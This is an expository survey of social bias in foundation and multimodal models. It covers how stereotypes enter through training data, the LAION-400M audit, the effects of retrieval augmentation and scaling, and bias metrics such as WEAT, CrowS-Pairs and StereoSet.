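# Social Bias in Large Foundation Models and the Use of External Knowledge to Reduce It in Multimodal Systems

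## Social bias, foundation models and external knowledge

Social bias in an AI model is a systematic difference in how the model describes, judges or serves people because of the group they belong to, or appear to belong to. For example, a translation program shows social bias if it translates "I am happy" into the masculine French form whenever the speaker's gender is unclear, and an image search does if it returns mostly men for the query "CEO". The difference must form a pattern across many people, so one wrong guess about one person is not social bias. Often the pattern follows a stereotype, which is a fixed and oversimplified belief about a group, such as the belief that secretaries are women. An anti-stereotype is the reverse of such a belief.

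Researchers define social bias in ways that lead to different judgments in hard cases. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, tie it to unequal treatment or outcomes that arise from historical and structural differences in power. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI*, treat bias as a systematic error relative to some ground truth. This second definition suits medical diagnosis, where a patient either has the disease or does not, but is poorly suited to a picture of an imaginary nurse, who has no correct gender.

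Most of these models are foundation models, a term that Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They also warned that every adapted model inherits the flaws of its base model. A stereotype in one base model can therefore appear in products from unrelated developers, such as a hiring tool and a photo album.

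Retraining a large model is expensive, which is one reason developers instead supply outside information to a model that is already trained. *Augmented Vision-Language Models* (Davis, Sadiq and colleagues, 2025) reviews many ways of doing this for models that handle images, usually to improve factual accuracy or reasoning. The effect on social bias is a separate question, because the added information can either correct stereotypes or introduce them.

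### Harms of portrayal and harms of allocation

An allocational harm occurs when a system gives members of one group less of something they need or want, such as a job interview or a correct diagnosis. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, describe the typical case as a prediction used to make a decision: a hiring model estimates how well a candidate would perform, and a medical model estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease. Gallegos and colleagues distinguish direct discrimination, where the system responds to group membership itself, from indirect discrimination, where it responds to a proxy. For example, a healthcare tool that never receives a patient's race can still disadvantage Black patients if it relies on data that correlates with race.

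Representational harms lie in how a group is portrayed. Some appear only across many outputs. Engelmann and Susser cite image searches that show women as smiling or beautiful and men as leaders or engineers, though no single picture of a smiling woman is objectionable. Other harms occur in a single output, as when an image tagger puts an animal label on a photograph of a Black person. A model can also harm a group by leaving it out or by giving it the customs and symbols of a dominant group. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) use the terms stereotyping, demeaning and erasure for roughly these three kinds of harm in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*.

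Erasure is the hardest of these to define. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) compares competing definitions and interprets Corvi and colleagues as concerned with the loss of socially meaningful differences between groups. On that interpretation, an even-handed sentence can do harm. Gallegos and colleagues cite "All lives matter" as a reply to "Black lives matter". This complicates any remedy that makes a model's answers about different groups identical.

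How far representational bias causes allocational bias is debatable. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls allocational bias a direct consequence of representational bias. That seems too strong, because a lending model can discriminate by postcode without portraying anybody. The more modest claim by Gallegos and colleagues, that harmful portrayals can help perpetuate unequal allocation, is easier to defend. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to summarise two applications, for example, acts on its portrayals of the applicants. Engelmann and Susser add that even an accurate portrayal of a group can help keep a harmful hierarchy in place, which matters for any attempt to reduce bias with facts.

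### How the models work

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, it predicts the next token in a text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next token a higher probability. Training minimises the sum of −log p(next token | tokens so far) over the whole collection of text. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call this self-supervised learning because the correct answers come from the text itself and nobody has to label it. The formula does not distinguish between grammar, fact and stereotype. If "she" follows "the secretary said" more often than "he" does in the training text, a model that favours "she" makes smaller errors. Developers usually continue with a second stage, which *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) divides into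 training on sample instructions with suitable responses and training on preferences about how a model should behave. The finished model writes by computing a probability for every possible token, picking one, appending it to the text and repeating the process.

An image-text matching model scores how well a text fits an image and does not generate text. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for a text. For each batch of N true pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) for the true pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N possible pairings. Radford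 and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held more than a billion pairings. After training, a user can classify a photograph by writing candidate captions, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a doctor", and choosing the one whose vector is closest to the photograph's. One caption is always closest, so this method gives an answer even when no caption fits, unless the user adds an option for that case.

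A model that answers questions about images combines an image encoder with a language model. In a common design, the encoder, often CLIP's, converts the image into a series of vectors, and a small connecting network translates these into the form in which the language model receives tokens. The language model then predicts an answer token by token, as it would for a text prompt. Associations about people can therefore come from either the encoder or the language model. Davis and colleagues reserve the term "vision-language model" for systems that produce text, but a wider usage that includes CLIP is also common and is more convenient for comparing biases.

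Text-to-image models work in the other direction, and many of them are diffusion models. Training adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's prompt. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains how CLIP's vectors can help guide this process. The prompt "a secretary at a desk" doesn't specify gender, age or skin colour, so the model has to supply them if the picture shows the secretary's face.

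### Where outside knowledge comes from and where it enters

External knowledge is information from a source outside the model's original training data or weights. The source may be a collection of documents or pictures, or a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples. A triple has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so a program can combine this triple with (Florence, located in, Italy) to find the country of Dante's birth. A bare triple has no room for qualifiers such as "often" or "in some countries", so a loose generalisation about an occupation has the same form as a definite fact such as a date of birth. Large graphs such as Wikidata and ConceptNet also reflect how people and programs selected their contents.

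Retrieval augmentation means looking up documents, facts or images when a request arrives and giving them to the model along with the request. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, divide a text system of this kind into a document collection, a retriever and a generator. In one common version, the retriever converts every document into a vector in advance. When a question arrives, the retriever converts it into a vector too, finds the nearest documents, perhaps ten, and adds them to the prompt, the text given to the generator, which is an ordinary language model. Bias can enter at each stage: the collection may contain stereotypes, the retriever may favour documents that confirm them even when the question is neutral, and the generator brings associations from its own training.

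Retrieval takes an extra step when the input is an image. Davis and colleagues describe systems that search with the image's vector, including one that takes a chest X-ray, finds the most similar passages from past radiology reports and gives them to a language model to use in writing a new report. Other systems write a caption for the image and search with that, which is simpler but loses whatever the caption omits. A caption that guesses someone's job wrongly would also lead the search to the wrong documents.

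Outside knowledge can enter a system at three points:

- **During training.** Developers use triples or documents as training material and so change the weights. The effect carries over to every later request, and nobody can remove it by deleting the source.
- **In the prompt.** The system adds retrieved passages, or triples written out as sentences, to a single request. In a variant that Davis and colleagues also cover, a separate network encodes part of a knowledge graph as vectors and feeds those to the model. The model's weights can stay as they were, and an operator can change the collection overnight.
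- **As a reference image.** An image generator receives a picture along with the words and conditions its output on both. A photograph that shows what a certain uniform looks like also shows a person wearing it, with a particular face and skin colour, and the generator may copy more than the uniform.

### One question, with and without a document

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the text-only case with a board meeting that could not start at nine because a man and a woman were late. The question is who the secretary was, and the permitted answers are the man, the woman and "unknown". The question is ambiguous because the context does not determine the answer, so "unknown" is correct. Abstention means answering "unknown" or otherwise declining to choose between people.

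If the model can rely only on its training, it has no information about this meeting. If it answers "the woman", the likely cause is the association between women and secretarial work, though it might also tend to pick whoever comes last in the sentence. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the collection of test questions that Zhang and colleagues draw on, controls for this by swapping the order of the two people. It also pairs each question with its complement ("who is bad at math?" with "who is good at math?"), so that a general preference for one label is not mistaken for a stereotype.

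If the system first retrieves a document, a sentence in it such as "women make the best secretaries" may bias the model towards answering "the woman", and one that praises male secretaries may bias it towards "the man". Neither sentence contains anything about the two latecomers, so the correct answer is still "unknown". But if the system retrieves minutes of the meeting, and they record that the woman ran it while the man took the notes, the correct answer is "the man". If the model still answers "the woman", a stereotype has overridden the evidence, and if it still answers "unknown", it has failed to use the evidence.

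True generalisations are a difficult case. An official statistic may correctly report that most secretaries in some country are women, and a retriever might well rank it highly. The statistic raises the odds that the woman in the question was the secretary, but it does not identify anybody. Parrish and colleagues are firm that, although older people are more likely on average to have trouble hearing, this does not justify attributing poor hearing to a particular older person in a story. For bias, then, the truth of a retrieved document matters less than whether it concerns the people in the question. According to Parrish and colleagues, a model that answers from a generalisation does two kinds of harm, because it reinforces the stereotype and applies it to an individual.

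### What can happen to the bias

To measure how a document affects a model's answers, a tester asks the same model the same questions with and without the document. The invented counts below show possible results for 100 ambiguous questions like the one about the secretary.

| Condition | Stereotyped answer | Anti-stereotyped answer | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| With documents: reduction | 12 | 10 | 78 |
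| With documents: preservation | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| With documents: amplification | 55 | 5 | 40 |
| With documents: bias shift (reversal) | 10 | 35 | 55 |

Reducing bias should shrink the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, but a smaller gap alone does not show that bias has fallen. On 100 questions whose context does not contain the answer, a model could give 40 answers of each kind and show no gap, while still guessing about people 80 times. A model that always replied "unknown" would also score perfectly on these questions, so the tester has to add questions whose context contains the answer and check that the model still finds it.

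Preservation leaves the gap unchanged. Totals can stay the same even when documents push some answers towards the stereotype and others away from it, and only a question-by-question comparison reveals this. Amplification widens the gap in its original direction. The term has an older meaning in computer vision, where *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) uses it for a model that exaggerates the biases in its training data. For outside knowledge, the comparison is instead between the same model's answers with and without the added material. A further run with unrelated documents of similar length helps show whether the content or just the longer prompt made the difference.

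Bias shift, the easiest outcome to miss, is a change that lowers one bias score while bias reverses direction or grows in another category, group or type of error. The reversal in the table would appear in a tester's own figures, but growth elsewhere would appear only if the tester had also asked about religion or age, for example, after supplying documents on gender. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) argue for measuring such untargeted categories because a model's internal representations of different groups are entangled, so a change aimed at one may disturb another. Their argument concerns direct attempts to remove bias from text-only models, but the same check applies to retrieved material. Bias could also shift between types of error if the model stopped naming women as secretaries but began to answer "unknown" when the context plainly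 identified a woman as the chair. If it abstained just as often about men, however, it would have become less useful without becoming more biased.

With generated pictures, the tester must also decide what an unbiased result would be, since "unknown" is rarely available as an answer. Adewumi and colleagues would call a generator fair with regard to gender if it produced men and women with equal probability. Gallegos and colleagues list equal association as one of several possible standards, along with matching the proportions in a reference dataset. Suppose 90 per cent of a country's secretaries are women, and a generator draws women in 95 of 100 pictures of secretaries, but in only 60 of 100 after it receives reference images. Measured against equal shares, the bias falls from 45 percentage points to 10, but measured against the workforce, women go from being overrepresented by 5 points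 to being underrepresented by 30.

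## How training data put stereotypes into models

A model learns most of its associations about groups of people from its training data, without anyone writing a rule about gender or race.

### From co-occurrence to association

Suppose that in a collection of text, the words "the secretary said that" are followed by "she" 80 times and by "he" 20 times. If a language model gives "she" the probability p and "he" the probability 1 − p, its average loss on these examples is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.8. The loss there is 0.50 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 if the model gave both pronouns the same probability, so training pushes the model away from treating them equally. A model that then draws words according to their probabilities writes "she" about 80 per cent of the time, while one that always picks the most probable word writes "she" every time,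 making its output more skewed than the text it learned from.

The association also spreads to other words, because the model uses the same weights for every sentence. "Stenographer" appears in much the same contexts as "secretary", so the model represents the two words similarly. It may therefore favour "she" after "the stenographer said that" even if its training text rarely mentions a stenographer's gender.

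CLIP forms similar associations between words and pictures. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, give the loss that its training minimises. For image i in a batch, the image's part of the loss is

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ],

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is a number, learned in training, that controls how sharply the model separates good matches from poor ones. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption. If p_ij is the share of the sum that belongs to caption j, each training step raises the similarity of the true pair in proportion to 1 − p_ii and lowers that of every false pair in proportion to p_ij.

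A training set might contain a photograph of a woman at a desk with the caption "our secretary". Training moves the image and caption vectors closer together, but nothing in this one pair indicates whether "secretary" refers to the desk, the telephone, the long hair or the blouse. Over thousands of pairs, features that often appear with the word gain influence, and those that rarely do lose it. If most photographs captioned "secretary" show women, visual features associated with women end up close to the word, just as desks do. The false pairs, which are mismatched images and captions, push the word away from pictures that belong to other captions, and many of those pictures show men.

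With enough data and a flexible enough model, s/τ approaches log [P(image, text) / (P(image) P(text))], plus a constant. The score therefore depends on how much more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance. If women appeared in 45 per cent of all pictures of people but in 90 per cent of those captioned "secretary", the ratio would be 2 for women and about 0.18 for men. Al Sahili and colleagues point out that the training procedure never receives demographic labels, so social information can enter only through the captions. They add that common captions dominate the updates. Text-to-image models also learn from captioned pictures, so a model trained mostly on pictures of women captioned "secretary" will produce women more often than men when prompted with that word.

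### Stereotypes that the web exaggerates

Web data sometimes reflects the world, but it can also contain patterns that hardly exist offline. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) tests this using age because, unlike competence or warmth, age has a true value. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, yet women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Among celebrities whose real age at the time of the photograph was known, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia, so the gap was not only due to how people judge faces. In production and service industries, women were older than men in the census data for every year studied, but men appeared older in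 Google Images.

Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, an early open model from OpenAI, they measured how strongly 3,495 occupations and social roles were associated with men and with old age, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.87. They did not trace the association to particular training texts, and they left the question of how it spreads between platforms to later work. But their results weaken the argument that biased models only reflect reality, since a model that reproduced the web perfectly would still be wrong about women's ages.

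### An audit of LAION-400M

Researchers long had to infer what was in the training data from small samples, because nobody had labelled the people in a dataset of hundreds of millions of images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people in an open collection of some 400 million images paired with alt text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures. Some links had died, so the study used 375.7 million pairs, about 91 per cent of the original.

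The researchers first ran a program that draws a box around each person it detects, which produced 276.8 million boxes. A human annotator checked 200 images and found that 82.5 per cent were correct, 10 per cent had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5 per cent had a person without a box. The researchers then dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, below which automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

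To label perceived gender, they had three vision-language models classify each of 3 million sampled boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. They kept 100,000 examples, nearly all of which the three models had labelled identically, and used them to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled the whole dataset. The classifier matched the held-out labels 97.2 per cent of the time.

Classifying perceived race or ethnicity took an extra step because some groups are rare in the data. The researchers first used words in the alt text, such as country names, to find images likely to show people from each of seven groups. They again kept only the boxes on which the three models agreed, then trained a second classifier, which reached 87.4 per cent.

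Men made up about 42 per cent of the boxes and women 35 per cent. Only 17 per cent of the images with people showed both, so a model can easily attach a caption to one gender. The classifier labelled about 28 per cent of the boxes White, roughly four times as many as it labelled Black, the next largest group. It marked more than half of the boxes as unclear.

#### Crime and negative language

Girrbach and colleagues next collected every image whose alt text contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset.

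| Group | Change in share among crime-related images |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People labelled Middle Eastern were therefore about three times as common in these images as in the whole dataset. White people were probably still the largest group in these images, because they make up such a large share of the dataset. The captions' tone showed a similar pattern. Excluding neutral captions, 33 per cent of captions for images of men were negative, compared with 21 per cent for women. Among racial and ethnic groups, the figure was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40 per cent.

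The word list includes "criminal" and "thug", but also "arrest", "prosecution", "acquittal" and "battery", so the person in the picture may be a lawyer, a victim or a police officer, and a few captions may have nothing to do with crime. The figures are therefore too imprecise to measure how often the web portrays people as criminals. They describe what CLIP learns from more accurately, because contrastive training cannot mark who did what. If a photograph of a man whose shop burned down has "arson" in its caption, training on it still brings "arson" closer to his appearance in the model.

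#### How far to trust the race labels

Two people labelled 648 of the images by hand. Girrbach and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For race and ethnicity, kappa was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between the classifier and each person. The classifier therefore agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, and there is no reliable standard against which it could do much better. The categories mix skin colour, ancestry and region, and the labels record how someone looks to others, which may differ from how they identify. For gender, neither annotator labelled anyone male whom the classifier had labelled female, or the reverse, although the classifier sometimes relied on clothing when a body was mostly hidden. The labels have no non-binary category.

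Random errors in the race labels would mostly make the differences between groups look smaller than they are. Errors that depend on the setting would be more serious. The human annotators often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and the White and Middle Eastern groups have opposite results in the table. A classifier trained on images with country names in their captions might also have learned to label people in uniforms or headscarves "Middle Eastern", which would inflate the link with news about violence. Girrbach and colleagues tested a stricter version that accepted only confident labels, and their findings did not change. That makes a large distortion less likely, though some confident labels could still be wrong. The broad contrast between groups is credible, but the 206 per cent figure is much less precise than it appears.

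### How much of a model's bias co-occurrence predicts

Girrbach and colleagues used the labels to compare the dataset with models trained on it. For each social category, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they took the images that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. For CLIP models, they then measured how much closer the word's vector was to pictures of women than to pictures of men. For Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, they generated 100 usable pictures per category where possible and counted the women. They used only words that occurred at least 100 times in the dataset, which left 2,261 categories from one list and 356 from another.

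They then fitted a straight line that predicts a model's gender lean for each word from the word's gender lean in the dataset. R² measures the fit as the fraction of the variation between words that the line accounts for. On the larger list, R² for one CLIP model ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the photographs used to probe it, and was highest with photographs from LAION itself. Eleven other CLIP models gave similar results. The two versions of Stable Diffusion reached 0.64 and 0.63, although their training images came from LAION-5B, a larger relative of the audited dataset. Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that 60 to 70 per cent of gender bias is linearly predictable from direct co-occurrence.

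This is strong evidence that simple counts of who appears with which word explain much of why some words lean female and others male. The percentage does not mean that removing the co-occurrences would remove 60 to 70 per cent of the bias. Testing that would require training new models on altered data, which the researchers did not do. A good fit also does not rule out amplification. If women appear in 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the training images for three occupations, and in 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the generated ones, a straight line fits the numbers perfectly, with an R² of 1, yet the model has tripled each occupation's distance from an even split. R² would also not detect a model that shifted all occupations towards men by the same amount.

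Several things could account for the remaining 30 to 40 per cent. Girrbach and colleagues suggest indirect co-occurrence, in which a word picks up a gender from words that often appear near it, as "stenographer" might from "secretary". The order of the training data and the method for updating the weights may also matter. Replacing the straight line with more flexible curves raised R² by only one to three percentage points, so curved relationships explain little. Fits were also worse on the second word list, which has more general adjectives that often describe things other than people.

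The same analysis was inconclusive for race and ethnicity because too few captions paired a given social category with people who were not White. The audit therefore establishes a quantitative link between data and model only for gender. The crime figures show a pattern that a model could learn, but not how much of it any model learned.

### What filtering removes and what it adds

Developers usually filter web data before training on it, sometimes to remove harmful material but more often to remove poor-quality image-text pairs. Safety filters that examine only the images can miss harmful text. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane and colleagues (2023) found that hateful and aggressive alt text remained in LAION data even after strict filtering for images unsuitable for the workplace. Blurring faces does not fully solve the problem either. The best models from the filtering track of *DataComp*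 (2023), a project for comparing ways to select training data, were trained on images with blurred faces but still classified the gender and race of faces well above chance. Their errors were also uneven across groups. In one set of portraits, they misclassified about 21 per cent of Black men and 19 per cent of East Asian men as women.

Quality filters may even strengthen stereotypes. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) examined 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. Models trained on datasets filtered by sophisticated methods to improve performance tended to have more social bias in their vectors. Models with more bias also tended to do better on ordinary tasks, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. One plausible reason is that filters can pass on their own bias. LAION's makers, for instance,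 used CLIP to decide whether a picture and its caption matched. If CLIP already places "secretary" closer to women, a photograph of a male secretary gets a lower score and is slightly more likely to be left out of the next model's training data. The correlations fit this explanation but do not prove it, since a better model may simply learn every regularity in its data more accurately, including social ones.

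### What post-training suppresses

The later training that turns a language model into an assistant makes open stereotyping much rarer. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on ambiguous questions from BBQ, the test set with complementary questions about pairs of people. GPT-4 showed almost no bias on this test, correctly answering 98 per cent of the questions by saying that it lacked the information.

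Bai and colleagues then adapted a psychological test that measures associations without asking for opinions. The model receives a list of words and has to attach one of two group labels to each. In one run, GPT-4 attached "white" to all eight positive words, such as "marvelous" and "joyful", and "black" to all eight negative ones. Across eight text models and more than 33,000 prompts, the researchers found associations in the stereotyped direction for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

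The word test may not reflect real use, because it forces a choice that users rarely ask for. Its words also come from well-known experiments, so a model may be reproducing published results. Bai and colleagues partly address these problems with a second test, which asks for decisions. A model writes profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and is asked which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The models tended to give Ben the management workshop. Bias was weaker in these decisions than in the word test, and the models declined to answer in about a fifth of cases, though they never declined the word test. Post-training had evidently taught them to recognise some of the decisions as sensitive, but not the word lists.

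All eight models had been through post-training, so the comparison does not show what they were like before it. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with and without post-training and found that post-training increased bias on word-association tasks. When it was unclear whether "black" meant a race or a colour, the post-trained models were less likely to represent race in their early layers. Sun and colleagues propose that the models' safety behaviour is then not triggered, while the association between "black" and negative words still affects the answer.

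The résumé experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues is closer to everyday use. They had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, each for an applicant with a male or a female name. Applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés out of 100, older applicants did better, and age helped men more than women. The extra advantage for men was small, about one point for a 30-year difference in age, and young women scored higher than young men. Each résumé can look harmless and the pattern is visible only across many of them, so a filter for offensive statements could easily miss it. According to Stanford University (2025), the researchers criticise companies for relying too much on such simple filters.

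These experiments used text-only tasks and models from 2024 or earlier. They show that a model can pass a direct test and still keep the association, but they give no reliable estimate of how strong such associations are in the assistants of late 2026.

### Does scale cure bias?

More data from the same source should not, by itself, weaken a stereotype. If "she" follows "the secretary said that" in 80 of 100 cases, it will follow in roughly 800 of 1,000, and the best estimate of its probability is still 0.8. Some improvement is possible, however, because a larger collection contains more examples of rare combinations and a larger model can store more exceptions. LAION offers a good test because researchers have trained models of the same design on its version with 400 million image-text pairs and on a successor with about 2 billion.

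*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared models trained on a smaller and a larger dataset, with only one model for each. The larger dataset raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, by 1.5 per cent. But when the models had to label portraits, it halved the score for "human being" and raised the score for "criminal" twofold for Black women and fivefold for Black men. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 14 models. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced the result as showing that larger datasets make models more likely to label Black and Latino people as criminals, but this happened only in the larger models. In the smaller models, "criminal" labels for these groups decreased with more data. Models trained on more data also confused people with apes less often, so where "criminal" labels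 rose as this error fell, the added data had shifted the bias from one type of error to another.

Al Sahili and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two other collections of pictures of people, measuring how unevenly the models assigned crime-related labels and unflattering adjectives. They conclude that every bias measure got worse when LAION grew, but in their results table, which covers two model sizes, two image collections and six measures, bias rose in 14 cases and fell in 10. The source of the data made a clearer difference. With a large image encoder and 400 million pairs, replacing OpenAI's private dataset with LAION raised the gender gap in crime labels from 0.23 to 2.18 on one set of portraits, where 1 means that one group received the label twice as often as the other. The average racial gap fell from 5.28 to 2.76. Some of these gaps rest on few images, since the LAION model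 gave crime labels to only 3 per cent of the portraits, but the opposite changes suggest that size alone does not determine bias. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias* (2025), a study of four multilingual CLIP variants in ten languages, reports that adding languages does not solve the problem either.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, with tests of 194 image-text matching models of up to 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). It measures spurious correlations, which are shortcuts that hold in the training data but have no bearing on the task. Social bias is one example, and recognising a country car by the cow in the background is another. The CelebA test asks whether a celebrity is blonde, and the shortcut is gender, because blonde men are rare. The UrbanCars test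 asks whether a car is an urban or a country type, and has two misleading shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. For both tests, the paper reports accuracy on the group for which the model does worst.

| | ImageNet (overall accuracy) | CelebA (worst group) | UrbanCars (worst group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
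| Average change from a larger model, other factors equal | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

The last row matters most because larger models are often trained on better data. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger one did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 cases but worse on the hair-colour test in 16 of 26. On UrbanCars, the results were split almost evenly between larger and smaller models. Size helped mainly when the shortcuts led to the right answer. The correlation between size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and object both matched the car, and 0.16 when neither did.

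The smallest datasets partly explain why data quantity looks more useful in the table. Models trained on 13 million unfiltered pairs reached only 4 per cent on ImageNet, so they fail at nearly everything, with or without a shortcut. The larger LAION version has five times as much data as the smaller one, but average worst-group accuracy changed only from 79 to 76 per cent on hair colour and from 60 to 62 per cent on cars.

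Filtering training data can help a model ignore a misleading background without weakening what it has learned about men and women. Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection with gains of up to 25 points, but the 25-point gain comes from UrbanCars, which has no people in it. On the hair-colour test, the same two datasets give nearly equal results, at 78.0 and 77.7 per cent. The gain therefore need not contradict the finding by Ghate and colleagues that filtered data is associated with more bias.

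Models that write answers about images can be much larger than the ones in this comparison, and they show a similar weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns in realistic questions, and even the strongest models of the time often relied on the pattern instead of the image. Bai and colleagues found that larger text-only models tended to show stronger stereotyped associations in the word test, while bias in decisions had no clear relation to size.

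## How bias is measured

Some measures of bias use the vectors inside a model, some use the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and others use only its answers. Different measures can give conflicting results for the same model, as BBQ and the word-association test did for GPT-4.

### Associations between vectors

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two sets of target words, such as names common among white and Black Americans, with two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. For a target word w and attribute sets A and B, the association is

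s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B,

where cos is the cosine similarity between two words' vectors. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, give the effect size for target sets X and Y as

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

Suppose X contains "secretary" and "stenographer", Y contains "engineer" and "plumber", and the attributes are female and male words. If the four associations are 0.10, 0.06, −0.04 and −0.08, the means differ by 0.14, the standard deviation is 0.073, and d is about 1.9. A permutation test then checks how often other splits of the four words into two pairs give a larger difference.

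Because d is divided by the standard deviation, it does not reflect how large the associations are. If all four values were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.9. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, show that with one word in each target set, the effect size is always 2 or −2. By changing the attribute words, they made "door" more male than "curtain" in one test and more female in another. They call both results highly significant, but this is too strong, because two words can be divided in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. Longer word lists make this manipulation harder. They also object that, for two common kinds of word vector, WEAT can show bias in a neutral word if one set of attribute words is more frequent in the training text than the other, even when the lists are long. "Man" and "woman" are about equally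 frequent, but pleasant and unpleasant words may not be.

May and colleagues introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which applies the same formula to whole sentences. It inserts each word into a template with little meaning of its own, such as "This is Katie", and compares the sentences' vectors. One of its tests checks whether a model associates flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, a harmless association that a model would learn from most English text. For BERT, an early language model from Google, the effect size was 0.62 with sentences but only 0.22, and not significant, with single words. Because the test can miss this association, its failure to find racial bias in BERT is weak evidence that BERT has none. May and colleagues conclude that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that there is none, and *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores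 for word embeddings* (2024) makes the same point about WEAT.

### Preferences between sentences

Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, avoid vectors and ask which of two sentences a model finds more probable. Their collection has 1,508 pairs, written by crowdworkers in the United States, that differ only in the group they mention. One pair describes a discovery as unexpected from a "female astrophysicist" in one version and a "male astrophysicist" in the other. For each sentence S, the researchers calculate

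score(S) = Σ log P(u | all the other words in S),

where u runs through the words that both sentences share. They leave the differing words out of the sum because a name such as "John" could otherwise win simply by being common. The result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence has the higher score. The ideal is 50, so bias is the distance from 50 in either direction. BERT scored 60.5, and two later models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 64.1 and 67.0.

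The percentage ignores how strong each preference is. A model that finds every stereotyped sentence slightly more probable scores 100, while one with strong preferences that split evenly scores 50. Some pairs are also flawed. One replaces "mentally ill people" with "white people", which mixes disability with race. Another has the ungrammatical phrase "the Canada" in only one of its sentences, so a model could prefer the other sentence for its grammar. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that short, isolated sentences cannot capture bias that depends on a longer context.

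StereoSet, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, adds a check that the model can handle language at all. Each item offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated option. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", these are "soft", "determined" and "fish". The language modelling score (lms) is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one, and the stereotype score (ss) is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. The idealised score, ICAT, combines them:

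ICAT = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50.

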